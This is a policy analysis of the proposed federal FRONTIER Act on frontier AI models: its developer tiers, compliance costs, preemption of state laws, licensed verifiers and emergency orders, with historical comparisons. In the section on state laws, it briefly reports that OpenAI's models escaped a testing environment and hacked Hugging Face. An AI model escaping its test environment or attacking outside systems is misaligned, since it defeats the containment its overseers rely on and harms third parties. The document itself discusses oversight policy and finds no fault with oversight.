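Six weeks after the Commerce Department's action against Fable 5, Obernolte and Trahan proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, a bill on dangerous AI models. It rewrites the frontier-model parts of the draft they released in early June. The bill puts the most duties on the leading developers, but it also regulates challengers that the state laws mostly do not cover.

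### Three tiers of developer

Each tier in the bill adds to the duties of the one below. The lowest covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and must tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security about any critical safety incident within 72 hours.

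A developer counts as "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. About every three months, it must send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from models that its own staff use. It must also register, naming its main owners and paying a fee.

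A "very large" developer is one that has, over the same period, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It must also retain an independent verification organization, which reports at least every six months.

The bill's revenue threshold is $50 million over three years, while California's SB 53 sets its threshold at $500 million in one year. The bill's threshold therefore averages $16.7 million a year, a thirtieth of California's. Roll Call reported that the June draft defined a large developer as one with $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The bill's spending test excludes smaller developers, though, because a developer counts as large only if it also spends an average of at least $333 million a year on AI. Compliance costs of $2 million a year would therefore be at most about 0.6% of a large developer's AI spending.

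The July bill favours challengers more than the June draft does on the heaviest duty, which is to use a licensed verifier. A frontier developer with $1 billion in annual revenue would have needed a verifier under the draft. The same developer would not need one under the bill, which counts its revenue over three years, a total of $3 billion.

Requiring both tests means that a laboratory that has spent $5 billion but sells nothing stays in the lowest tier, however capable its models are. The definition of an affiliate covers companies linked through an intermediary but omits direct ownership, so a laboratory that a rich parent owns directly might not have to count the parent's revenue. This is probably a drafting error, but it would favour challengers with rich parents, which need help least.

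### Three invented companies

Suppose a start-up has never trained a model with more than 10^24 operations. A challenger has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and over three years it has earned $60 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI. A leader has trained a model with 10^27 operations, earned $30 billion and spent $40 billion.

| | Start-up | Challenger | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on each new frontier model | no | yes | yes |
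| Incident reports within 72 hours | no | yes | yes |
| Published safety framework | no | yes | yes |
| Annual compliance audit | no | yes | yes |
| Quarterly summary of internal risks | no | yes | yes |
| Registration and fee | no | yes | yes |
| Licensed verifier | no | no | yes |
| Emergency order possible | only through a supplier | yes | yes |

The state frontier laws would require much less of the challenger, whose revenue averages $20 million a year. The federal bill adds everything in rows three to six.

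If those four duties cost $2 million a year, they would take 10% of the challenger's annual revenue but only 0.4% of the $500 million a year it spends on AI. If the leader paid the same $2 million plus $10 million for its verifier, the $12 million total would be 0.12% of its revenue and 0.09% of its AI spending. The challenger would pay a sixth as much as the leader, but over four times as much as a share of AI spending.

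AI spending is the better measure, since a company at the challenger's stage relies on investors' money. Investors who have put in $1.5 billion are unlikely to withdraw over $2 million a year. The leader doesn't gain much from the trade either. If it now spends $2.4 million complying with three similar state laws, the bill adds $9.6 million to its costs and only about $2 million to the challenger's.

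The fines would be harder on the challenger than on the leader. A company in any tier could owe up to $1 million a day for breaking the reporting rules, whereas California and Illinois do not impose such fines on companies in the lowest tier. Twenty days at the maximum would cost the challenger a year's revenue, while the leader's annual revenue would cover 27 years. Courts would presumably go easier on a small company, but its lawyers would have to plan for the maximum.

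Some smaller provisions also favour established companies. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% of it, including former owners from the past five years, while a publicly traded one need name only holders of 50% or more. A company that becomes large after the law's first year gets 90 days to write a framework, register and find an auditor. The leaders already publish frameworks under SB 53 and would mostly just revise them.

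The start-up has no federal duties as long as it trains its own small models. Its position is less certain if it fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. The bill counts the computing used in the original training run together with any later modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a ten-person firm that downloads and adapts a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has made a frontier model, and would have to file reports or face the same fines. On the other reading, only the company that did the original training counts. The second reading is more sensible, but the sponsors should settle the question in the text, because this is the only case in which the federal duties could fall on a small company.

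### What section 9 takes from the states

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets.

This is much closer to Bullock's one-to-one preemption than the June draft was. California's AB 2013 concerns training data in general, so it would survive, although Lori Trahan's office had listed it among the laws the draft would displace. Colorado's SB 189 and state laws protecting minors would survive too. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the draft, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Trahan's office. Bullock called the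 bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", with some flaws left to fix.

His praise appears in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Trahan's office. Endorsements collected by a sponsor are poor evidence of a bill's merits, but none of the ten comes from an AI developer, which would be surprising if the leading developers had written the bill for themselves.

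In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the preemption that remained in the bill and to its lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

The word "new" in section 9 could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, or only duties that states adopt after the bill becomes law. SB 53 would survive under the second reading because it is already in force. The sponsors plainly intend the first, since their summary names SB 53 as a target, but courts give more weight to a statute's words than to a sponsor's summary.

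The bill protects developers of every size from state laws, though its federal duties depend on size. Section 9 defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, so the hypothetical start-up gets the same protection as the leader without any federal duties. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, praised the bill for regulating a handful of companies and leaving "the rest of the ecosystem alone".

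For now the start-up gains little from this protection, because none of the three frontier laws applies to it. The protection matters more for later laws. If a state wanted to lower its compute threshold to 10^25 operations to cover more efficient models, section 9 would stop the state from applying its reporting and audit duties to them. That would help an efficient challenger, but it would equally help a rich company that kept all its models under 10^26 operations.

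The third subject is broader than its heading. The first two are limited to catastrophic risk, but the third covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without that limit. Read literally, it would bar a state from making the developer of a medical chatbot report injuries to adult patients, unless the duty came from a general law that did not single out AI developers. Small companies sell many such products, so this part of section 9 may save them the most.

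States could still impose some requirements that cost developers more than reporting does. A rule that a model must have certain safeguards is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. On a plain reading, section 9 blocks neither the baseline standards nor the emergency shutdown power that California's governor has recommended. Courts might still strike these down for obstructing the federal scheme. If they did not, the bill would let California dictate a developer's precautions but not ask what they are, although a start-up would prefer having to report them.

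The section rules out state licences for frontier models, because its second subject includes any catastrophic-risk requirement to obtain approval before training or releasing a model. The bill creates no federal licence either. A large developer must register to operate a frontier model, but it only has to file a form and pay, and the Under Secretary has no power to refuse. Licensing did the most to protect established firms in transport, so on this point the bill is better for challengers than leaving the states free to act.

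The protection from state laws is also permanent, unlike the three-year freeze in the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive court review. If judges struck down the federal duties but left section 9 in force, every developer would be free of both state and federal rules on those subjects. The leading developers would gain most because they carry most of the federal duties.

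### Thresholds that only go up

The Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. In deciding whether to raise them, the official must take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", although greater efficiency is usually a reason to lower a compute threshold.

This is mostly a safeguard for competition, because a leading developer that wanted to burden smaller rivals could lobby the Under Secretary only to exempt companies, not to bring more in. If the compute threshold rose to 10^27 operations, the hypothetical challenger would lose all its duties. The leader would escape as well, because its largest model used exactly 10^27 operations and the bill covers only models above the threshold.

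Section 9 applies whether or not the federal duties cover a company, so raising a threshold would free some companies from the federal rules without restoring the states' power to regulate them. One official could therefore turn part of the bill into a moratorium. The criteria limit this power by requiring thresholds that still cover developers whose work poses catastrophic risk, and a court could overturn an increase that ignored the criteria. But someone would have to sue, and the companies freed from regulation would have no reason to.

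The Under Secretary also writes the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the bill has developers build on "widely-accepted" industry practice. At the frontier, that practice is largely what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to specify results instead of methods.

Enforcement is less concentrated than rulemaking. A state attorney general who signs up can receive incident reports and sue for violations of the federal rules, so the leading developers would have to win over more than one prosecutor. But if the federal Attorney General sues over the same violations, the state's case must wait, so a Justice Department friendly to the developers could delay a strong state case by filing a weak one.

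### Licensed verifiers and their immunity

Verifiers are the main burden that falls only on the leading developers. The developer chooses its verifier from those the Under Secretary has licensed, and each verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry. The verifier gets access to the developer's staff and unredacted records. If it finds a failing, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier gives an opinion on that response a week later.

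The bill shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits almost completely. If a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, people who lost property cannot sue them. Victims who were seriously injured, and the families of those killed, must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that followed the rules has not committed wilful misconduct.

The immunity probably helps competition among verifiers. A small assessment firm could never insure itself against a billion-dollar claim, so without immunity only the largest auditing companies might enter. More verifiers would mean fewer bottlenecks. But immunity also leaves a verifier that depends on a leading developer's fees with less to fear from being lenient. The remaining check is its licence, which the Under Secretary must revoke if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had flagged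 the problem and the developer ignored it. Developers themselves get no immunity, not even a conditional liability shield, which would have favoured the companies best able to pay for it.

A shortage of experts could hurt the challenger more than the leader. The leader does not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first licensed verifier has room for a client. The duty to hire a compliance auditor is not delayed in this way, and the auditor needs experience with people who understand frontier safety. There are few such people, and the leaders will be hiring them for both jobs. The bill requires an annual government report on the number of verifiers and their barriers to entry, but no such report on AI developers.

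The verifier's opinion could also become a selling point. A hospital worried about legal risk might prefer an AI model with a licensed verifier's report, much as some websites kept their largest suppliers after the GDPR. The bill defines these assessments only for very large developers. The sponsors could fix this by letting smaller developers volunteer for an assessment.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if its developer is in the lowest tier. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding. No court can review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day.

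One provisional order and one final order could together keep a model off the market for 135 days. If the invented challenger sells only one model, it would lose 37% of a year's sales, about $7.4 million, and perhaps some customers permanently. The leader could keep selling its previous model. But the leaders are the most likely targets because they build the most capable models, and an order against one of them would give everyone else time to catch up.

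Orders can also affect other companies' products. By default, they apply to models modified from the suspended one and to later models trained largely on its outputs. The text binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them, so it might not cover a start-up that had independently adapted a downloaded copy. But with fines on that scale, the start-up would probably stop selling its model rather than risk violating the order.

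The greater worry is favouritism. The Secretary is a political appointee and need only consult the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints. A leading developer on good terms with the administration could press for an order against a rival. The bill would make this harder than it is today by requiring the Secretary to give written reasons, notify Congress within three days, and bear the burden of proof at any hearing the developer demands. It would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented the improvised action against Fable 5, although a department could still act on other grounds, such as foreign access to the technology.

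### Versions that keep stronger state laws

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Her revision and the outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would both keep stronger state laws in force. That would make the federal rules closer to a minimum standard, whereas the July bill would make them a maximum.

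If Trahan's tiers stayed as they were in July, the change would cost the challenger almost nothing. The heaviest duties in the state frontier laws start at $500 million in annual revenue, so the challenger would owe only the federal duties and a few light state ones until its revenue had grown 25-fold. If each of three state laws repeated 90% of a $2 million federal regime, the remaining 10% would add $200,000 per state, or $600,000 in all, to the leader's costs of $12 million.

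A federal floor would have a larger effect on who controls the rules. A leading developer that won a lenient framework rule from the Under Secretary would still have to comply with Illinois law, and if the federal threshold rose too far, a state could cover the companies left out. A floor would also restore the bargaining power in Congress that states lose under a permanent ceiling. It is therefore the better design on the tests of entrenchment, and the added paperwork would be a small burden for every company large enough to be covered.

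The start-up is the one that might prefer the July version, because under a federal floor states could again write catastrophic-risk duties for small developers, and a state could adopt an exclusionary rule that a leading developer had lobbied for. Such a rule would close only that state's market, but California may account for most of a small company's business.

### The Senate talks

A bill must also pass the Senate, where Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar took part in separate talks. In early September these talks looked like the quickest route to a law. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators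 were divided over how far to go.

The draft that emerged from the talks was tougher than the House bill in at least one respect. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

Each of those could favour the leaders more than anything in the FRONTIER Act. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable care without listing what it must do, and courts often judge what is reasonable by industry practice. A challenger with an unusual but safe method would have to defend it in court, possibly against a plaintiff who cited OpenAI's practice as the norm. The power to block could be a rare response to imminent danger, like the House bill's emergency orders. If every model had to pass a review before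 release, the power would become a licensing requirement, and the wait would hurt challengers most. A general override of state laws would reach much further than section 9.

President Trump was the other obstacle. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, quoted Thune on rules for frontier models: "Guardrails there make sense to me." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the next day that there was no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Thune then told Axios that the President was "not really dug in", as Kight (2026) reported in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*. But the talks had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bill before the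 election.

### How the proposals rate

The table applies the tests of entrenchment to each proposal, with the state frontier laws as the alternative and assuming that Trahan's revision does not change the July tiers.

| | Cost to a challenger | Delay before it can sell | Leaders' influence over the rules | Risk of entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | small | none, unless verifiers are scarce | moderate, for three years | low |
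| FRONTIER Act, July | small, but above state law | only under an emergency order | moderate, with no end date | low at first, rising with time |
| Trahan's November revision | about the same as July | about the same as July | limited by the states | lowest |
| SAFE AI Act outline | depends on its federal duties | depends on its federal duties | limited by the states | probably low |
| Senate draft, September | uncertain, through lawsuits | long, if blocking becomes routine review | high | highest |

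The ratings for the June and July versions are close, and a reader who worries mainly about paperwork might reverse them, because the June version did not require a challenger to have a framework or an audit. The July bill's lack of an end date seems more important. A $2 million duty will not decide who reaches the frontier, but a ceiling that one official can lower and states can never exceed gives the leading developers a reason to lobby every year.

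### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party, and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to debate and amend it in September. He also wanted new rules on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in September.

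Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Republicans, who have led both chambers since 2025, also lose control of Congress that month. This should strengthen the Democrats, who have objected most to losing state laws, and improve the chances of a floor like the one in Trahan's revision.

A federal AI law in 2027 would still need Trump's signature unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override his veto. A Democratic sponsor who wants that signature may have to offer to restore the ceiling on state rules. *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the statement from Obernolte's office announcing the July bill, promised a uniform national standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", and Obernolte would find it harder to defend a bill on those grounds if it let states go further.

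## Would one federal standard make frontier AI safer?

A uniform rule can save companies money and still leave the public less safe, so the claim that preemption improves safety needs its own evidence. The history of regulating railroad couplers, home loans and car exhaust provides some, but it is mixed.

### Couplers and brakes

In the 1880s, railroad workers stepped between freight cars to link them by hand and stopped trains by turning hand brakes on top of the moving cars. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history for the Federal Railroad Administration, reports that one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died on the job in 1893. Several states had passed safety laws, but their requirements conflicted, and cars that crossed state lines had to couple with other companies' cars. The railroads had resisted safety laws for most of the 1880s, but their trade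 association eventually backed a federal one because it would supersede the states' rules (Lawyers, Guns & Money, *This Day in Labor History*, 2022).

The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 required railroads to fit automatic couplers, and enough power brakes for the engineer to control the train, by January 1898. The Interstate Commerce Commission granted extensions until August 1900. The table shows McDonald's counts of trainmen killed while coupling or uncoupling cars, and death and injury rates calculated from his figures.

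| Year | Trainmen | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 | Injuries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Over the fifteen years, the death rate fell by 59% and the injury rate by 77%. Some of that would have happened without the law. Railroads had begun fitting the equipment after 1888 because it also raised productivity, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. The largest one-year drop in the death rate came in 1894, four years before the original deadline. Two other figures suggest that the law helped. Injuries per worker fell by almost half in the two years after the final deadline. Between 1895 and 1901, the American coupling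 death rate fell by 35%, from 1.20 to 0.78 per thousand, while the British rate fell by 11%, from 0.83 to 0.74.

Even so, an American trainman was more likely to die at work in 1901 than in 1895. In Aldrich's figures, the death rate from coupling and braking fell, but the rate from all other causes rose from about 2.8 to 4.5 per thousand. Congress had regulated only coupling and braking. In 1907, nearly 12,000 passengers, workers and others died on the railroads, according to the publisher's description of *Death Rode the Rails* (Aldrich 2010).

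Aldrich credits much of the later improvement to laws that made accidents expensive. A 1908 federal law made it easier for railroad workers to win damages, raising the cost of a worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000. New York passed a workers' compensation law in 1910, and 44 states passed their own between 1911 and 1921. Large companies responded by guarding machines and setting up safety departments. A national equipment standard addressed one known danger, while liability, much of it under state law, gave employers a reason to look for dangers nobody had listed.

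Railroad couplers suited a single rule because cars had to fit together and engineers already had a device that worked. A single set of rules also suited aviation. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that Congress created a federal aviation agency in 1958 after fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules. In both cases, different rules were themselves dangerous. Different developers' AI models do not have to fit together in this way, and no tested device removes the risk of losing control of one.

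### A federal rule weaker than the state laws

Mortgage lending shows what can happen when a weaker federal rule replaces state laws. Starting in 1999, North Carolina and then other states passed laws against predatory home loans, restricting terms such as heavy penalties for early repayment. In January 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, exempted those banks from most of these laws. It substituted a much more general federal rule against lending without regard to the borrower's ability to repay.

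Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar compared national banks in states with these laws to those in states without them. After the exemption, the banks it freed made significantly more loans with early-repayment penalties. In counties where national banks had a large market share, competing lenders still bound by state law also began to use more of the risky terms that their states had not restricted. Lei Ding and three co-authors studied defaults and found that the exemption was associated with riskier lending by the banks it covered.

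The exemption did not cause the mortgage crisis by itself. Many of the worst loans came from mortgage companies that the states regulated, and some states regulated them badly. But the studies are good evidence that a federal ceiling can make a market riskier when the federal regulator is less demanding than the states. In 2010, Congress narrowed the exemption and created a federal consumer agency whose rules states may exceed.

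### California's separate standard for cars

Since 1967, California has been able to ask for permission to set stricter emission limits on new cars than the rest of the country. In 1977, Congress let other states adopt California's limits if they copied them exactly. More than a dozen have done so, and carmakers never faced fifty different rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry learned it could manage two standards but not more.

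The arrangement let one state try out rules before the country adopted them. California passed a law on greenhouse gases from cars in 2002, and the federal government later set matching national limits, starting with 2012 models. Federal standards were tightening over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much California's rules improved the air. The arrangement also depends on federal consent. In June 2025, President Trump signed resolutions of Congress that revoked the state's permission for several of its newest rules, including one that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. California and other states sued.

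An AI law could copy this arrangement by allowing one stricter standard alongside the federal one. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) argues that oversight by several jurisdictions is more resilient than uniformity, and discusses such waivers as one way to share authority. The three frontier laws are already close to a single alternative standard because they share a template.

### What federal agencies can do that states cannot

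The strongest argument for federal regulation of frontier AI concerns expertise. Bullock thinks AI may require serious regulation within ten years, possibly within two. He thinks only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional authority to do this work when it involves national security. An agency cannot build that competence in a few months, so he wants Congress to start now. Fu and Phillips-Robins make a similar point about medicines, which thousands of Food and Drug Administration scientists evaluate.

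Bullock's main example is xAI's safety framework. SB 53 sets no minimum quality, so xAI can comply with what he calls a "barebones" document that describes its precautions in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand the detail that other developers' frameworks usually contain. New York's financial regulator has some power to write rules under the RAISE Act, but Bullock doubts that it could regulate California software companies as rigorously as a federal department could.

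He sees the same weakness in the Illinois audits. The act requires auditors to follow accepted standards and show competence, but it gives no agency explicit power to define either. Developers pay the auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble. A federal agency could set conflict-of-interest rules, license auditors and revoke their licences.

Only part of that argument carries over to the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require federal minimum standards for safety frameworks within 180 days and a review of them at least once a year, so a document like xAI's might no longer be enough. Railroad regulators used a similar power well. After a 1903 law required power brakes on half the cars in a train, the Interstate Commerce Commission raised the share to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910. The bill would also require federal rules for the licensed verifiers that assess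 the largest developers.

But the annual audit of other large developers follows the Illinois approach. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives requires "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", the same words Bullock finds too vague in Illinois. It does not require a federal licence for these auditors or detailed rules on how they should work.

Under the bill, verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits could therefore pass despite a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, because the expected loss is $10 billion. The people harmed might not be the ones who benefit. Still, this test is stricter than any in the three state laws, which do not require a developer's precautions to be adequate.

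A very large developer could also fail the test without breaking the law. The bill would fine a developer for not replying to the verifier's recommendations, but not for replying that it will do nothing. The verifier's opinion would go to the government, and the verifier would have to refer any imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce. Bullock pointed out a similar gap in the June draft, and the July bill did not close it.

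### What the states have done with their laws

States cannot match a federal agency's expertise, but they acted while Congress was still debating. Federal drafters also took transparency provisions from California and the auditors' competence test from Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

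State attorneys general have also started investigations. On 12 June 2026, as part of an investigation by a coalition of states, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on advertising, health data, how the company keeps users engaged, its treatment of minors and older people, and its models' tendency to flatter users. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reports that the White House was then negotiating to block some state AI laws in exchange for supporting a children's online safety bill. Whether a preemption clause would stop such an investigation depends on its wording. The FRONTIER Act probably would not, because it protects general laws and laws on minors, and flattery is not a catastrophic risk.

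The subpoena is better evidence about consumer protection than about frontier safety. A more relevant test came when OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. SB 53 did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and a broader bill, SB 1047, that the governor had vetoed earlier, said that leaving such incidents out was a mistake.

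The FRONTIER Act has no such condition and counts any loss of control over a frontier model, so a company would have to report a similar hack to the federal government. On this point, the federal text is clearly better for safety than the California law it would displace.

But California could respond without waiting for Congress. After the hack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state could no longer do so under the bill's third subject, incident reporting. In late September, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*).

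In mid-November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public. The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim that does not depend on any AI statute, so the FRONTIER Act would probably still allow the suit, which is the most forceful state action on frontier safety so far.

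SB 53 has achieved less in enforcement. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have broken the law with its latest releases by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint shows a practical use of the law, because outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published commitments. But California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53, and no court has ruled on the November lawsuit. Eleven months is a short time to judge a law, though the state's best tools so far have come from its general laws.

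### A year with neither set of rules

The FRONTIER Act would apparently preempt the state laws a year before it required large developers to have a federal safety framework, an annual audit or a registration. Those requirements would start a year after the bill became law. Section 9, which preempts the state rules, has no start date, and laws normally take effect when they are enacted.

Suppose Congress enacted the July text on 1 July 2027.

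| Date | What would change |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | States can no longer enforce their rules on frameworks, audits and incident reports. Federal reports on new models begin. |
| 28 December 2027 | Deadline for the federal incident-reporting channel, the minimum standards for frameworks and the licensing rules for verifiers |
| 1 July 2028 | Federal framework, audit and registration duties begin for large developers |
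| One year after the first suitable verifier gets a licence | The largest developers must have a verifier |

The gap in incident reporting could last six months. The duty to report within 72 hours would take effect immediately, but developers would have to use a federal channel that might not exist yet, and states could no longer require their own reports. If a model put lives at immediate risk, the developer would still have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

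The gap would last a year for frameworks. The leading developers would probably leave their existing frameworks online, since taking them down would look bad. But during that year, neither California nor any federal official could fine a company for breaking its framework. The bill stops states from enforcing these laws as well as adopting new ones, so it might also end a pending case about an earlier violation.

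The verification duty could take far longer to begin. If the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issued the licensing rules on time and licensed a verifier the same day, the duty would begin about eighteen months after enactment. If the Under Secretary never licensed a verifier, it would never begin. The railroads' experience is a warning, because the Interstate Commerce Commission's extensions turned a wait of nearly five years into one of more than seven.

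There would be no gap if section 9 applied only to duties that states adopt later, but the sponsors do not seem to intend that reading. They could close the gap by letting each state rule lapse only when the matching federal duty begins. The bill already provides a similar transition for developers, who would get at least 180 days before any change to its thresholds took effect. Without such a fix, the gap would be a milder version of the one ERISA left in health insurance.

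### How Washington has used its discretion

The federal government has already used its power over frontier models once. On 12 June 2026, the same day that New York subpoenaed OpenAI, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, reports that two models were withdrawn and that both returned on 1 July, less than three weeks later.

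The order shows a federal advantage, because no state could have taken a model off the market nationwide so quickly. It is harder to say whether the order made anyone safer. A vulnerability in Fable 5 prompted it, and Bullock notes that people disagree about how serious the vulnerability was. The government had no procedure for settling that question before it acted.

The voluntary testing programme that Trump set up in June is even harder to judge from outside than xAI's framework, which is thin but public. The Information reported in November 2026 that officials would not disclose how the programme works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Some secrecy is reasonable, since the details of a hacking test could help hackers. But if the government does not say which risks it tests for or what happens when a model fails, outsiders cannot tell whether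 the programme is demanding.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would come with more safeguards than the one against Fable 5, but they have two weaknesses. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published methods for making one, so a Secretary who published none could skip the assessment. The orders also would not cover advanced models below the compute threshold, and according to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below it. If one of them became dangerous, the government would probably fall back on export controls or another power designed for a different purpose.

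### What a single point of failure would cost

Federal regulation works only if federal officials want it to, and the bill would give most of the power to the Secretary of Commerce and someone the Secretary appoints. Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock still thinks the legal powers would be worth having, since a later official, or Lutnick himself after a frightening incident, could use them.

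State attorneys general would provide some backup by enforcing the federal rules. Congress took this approach to nutrition labels, writing tough rules that states could enforce but not change. But states could not make up for a weak federal standard. The Justice Department, which has already sided with xAI against two states, could also put state enforcement cases on hold.

A rough calculation illustrates how state laws could back up a federal regulator. Suppose the federal regulator catches 70% of serious safety lapses and each of three states independently catches 30%. Together they catch about 90%, reducing the share missed from 30% to 10%. If the federal regulator stops trying, the states still catch about 66%. In that case, if a federal ceiling had removed the state laws, almost nobody would be looking for lapses. These figures overstate how much the states would add, because the regulators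 would read many of the same company documents and tend to miss the same things.

Keeping the state laws would cost little compared with a major accident. If complying with three overlapping state laws on top of a federal one costs a leading developer $600,000 a year, as assumed earlier, five developers would pay $3 million a year. Keeping the state laws would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by 0.3 percentage points, even without counting any deaths.

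The calculation covers disclosure and reporting laws. A power to shut models down is different, because every additional government that holds it could use it wrongly. The three state frontier laws contain no such power, but the California governor's November proposals do. A federal floor could keep the state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports while reserving emergency shutdowns for the federal government. The July bill would instead remove the states' reporting rules but apparently leave California free to order a shutdown.
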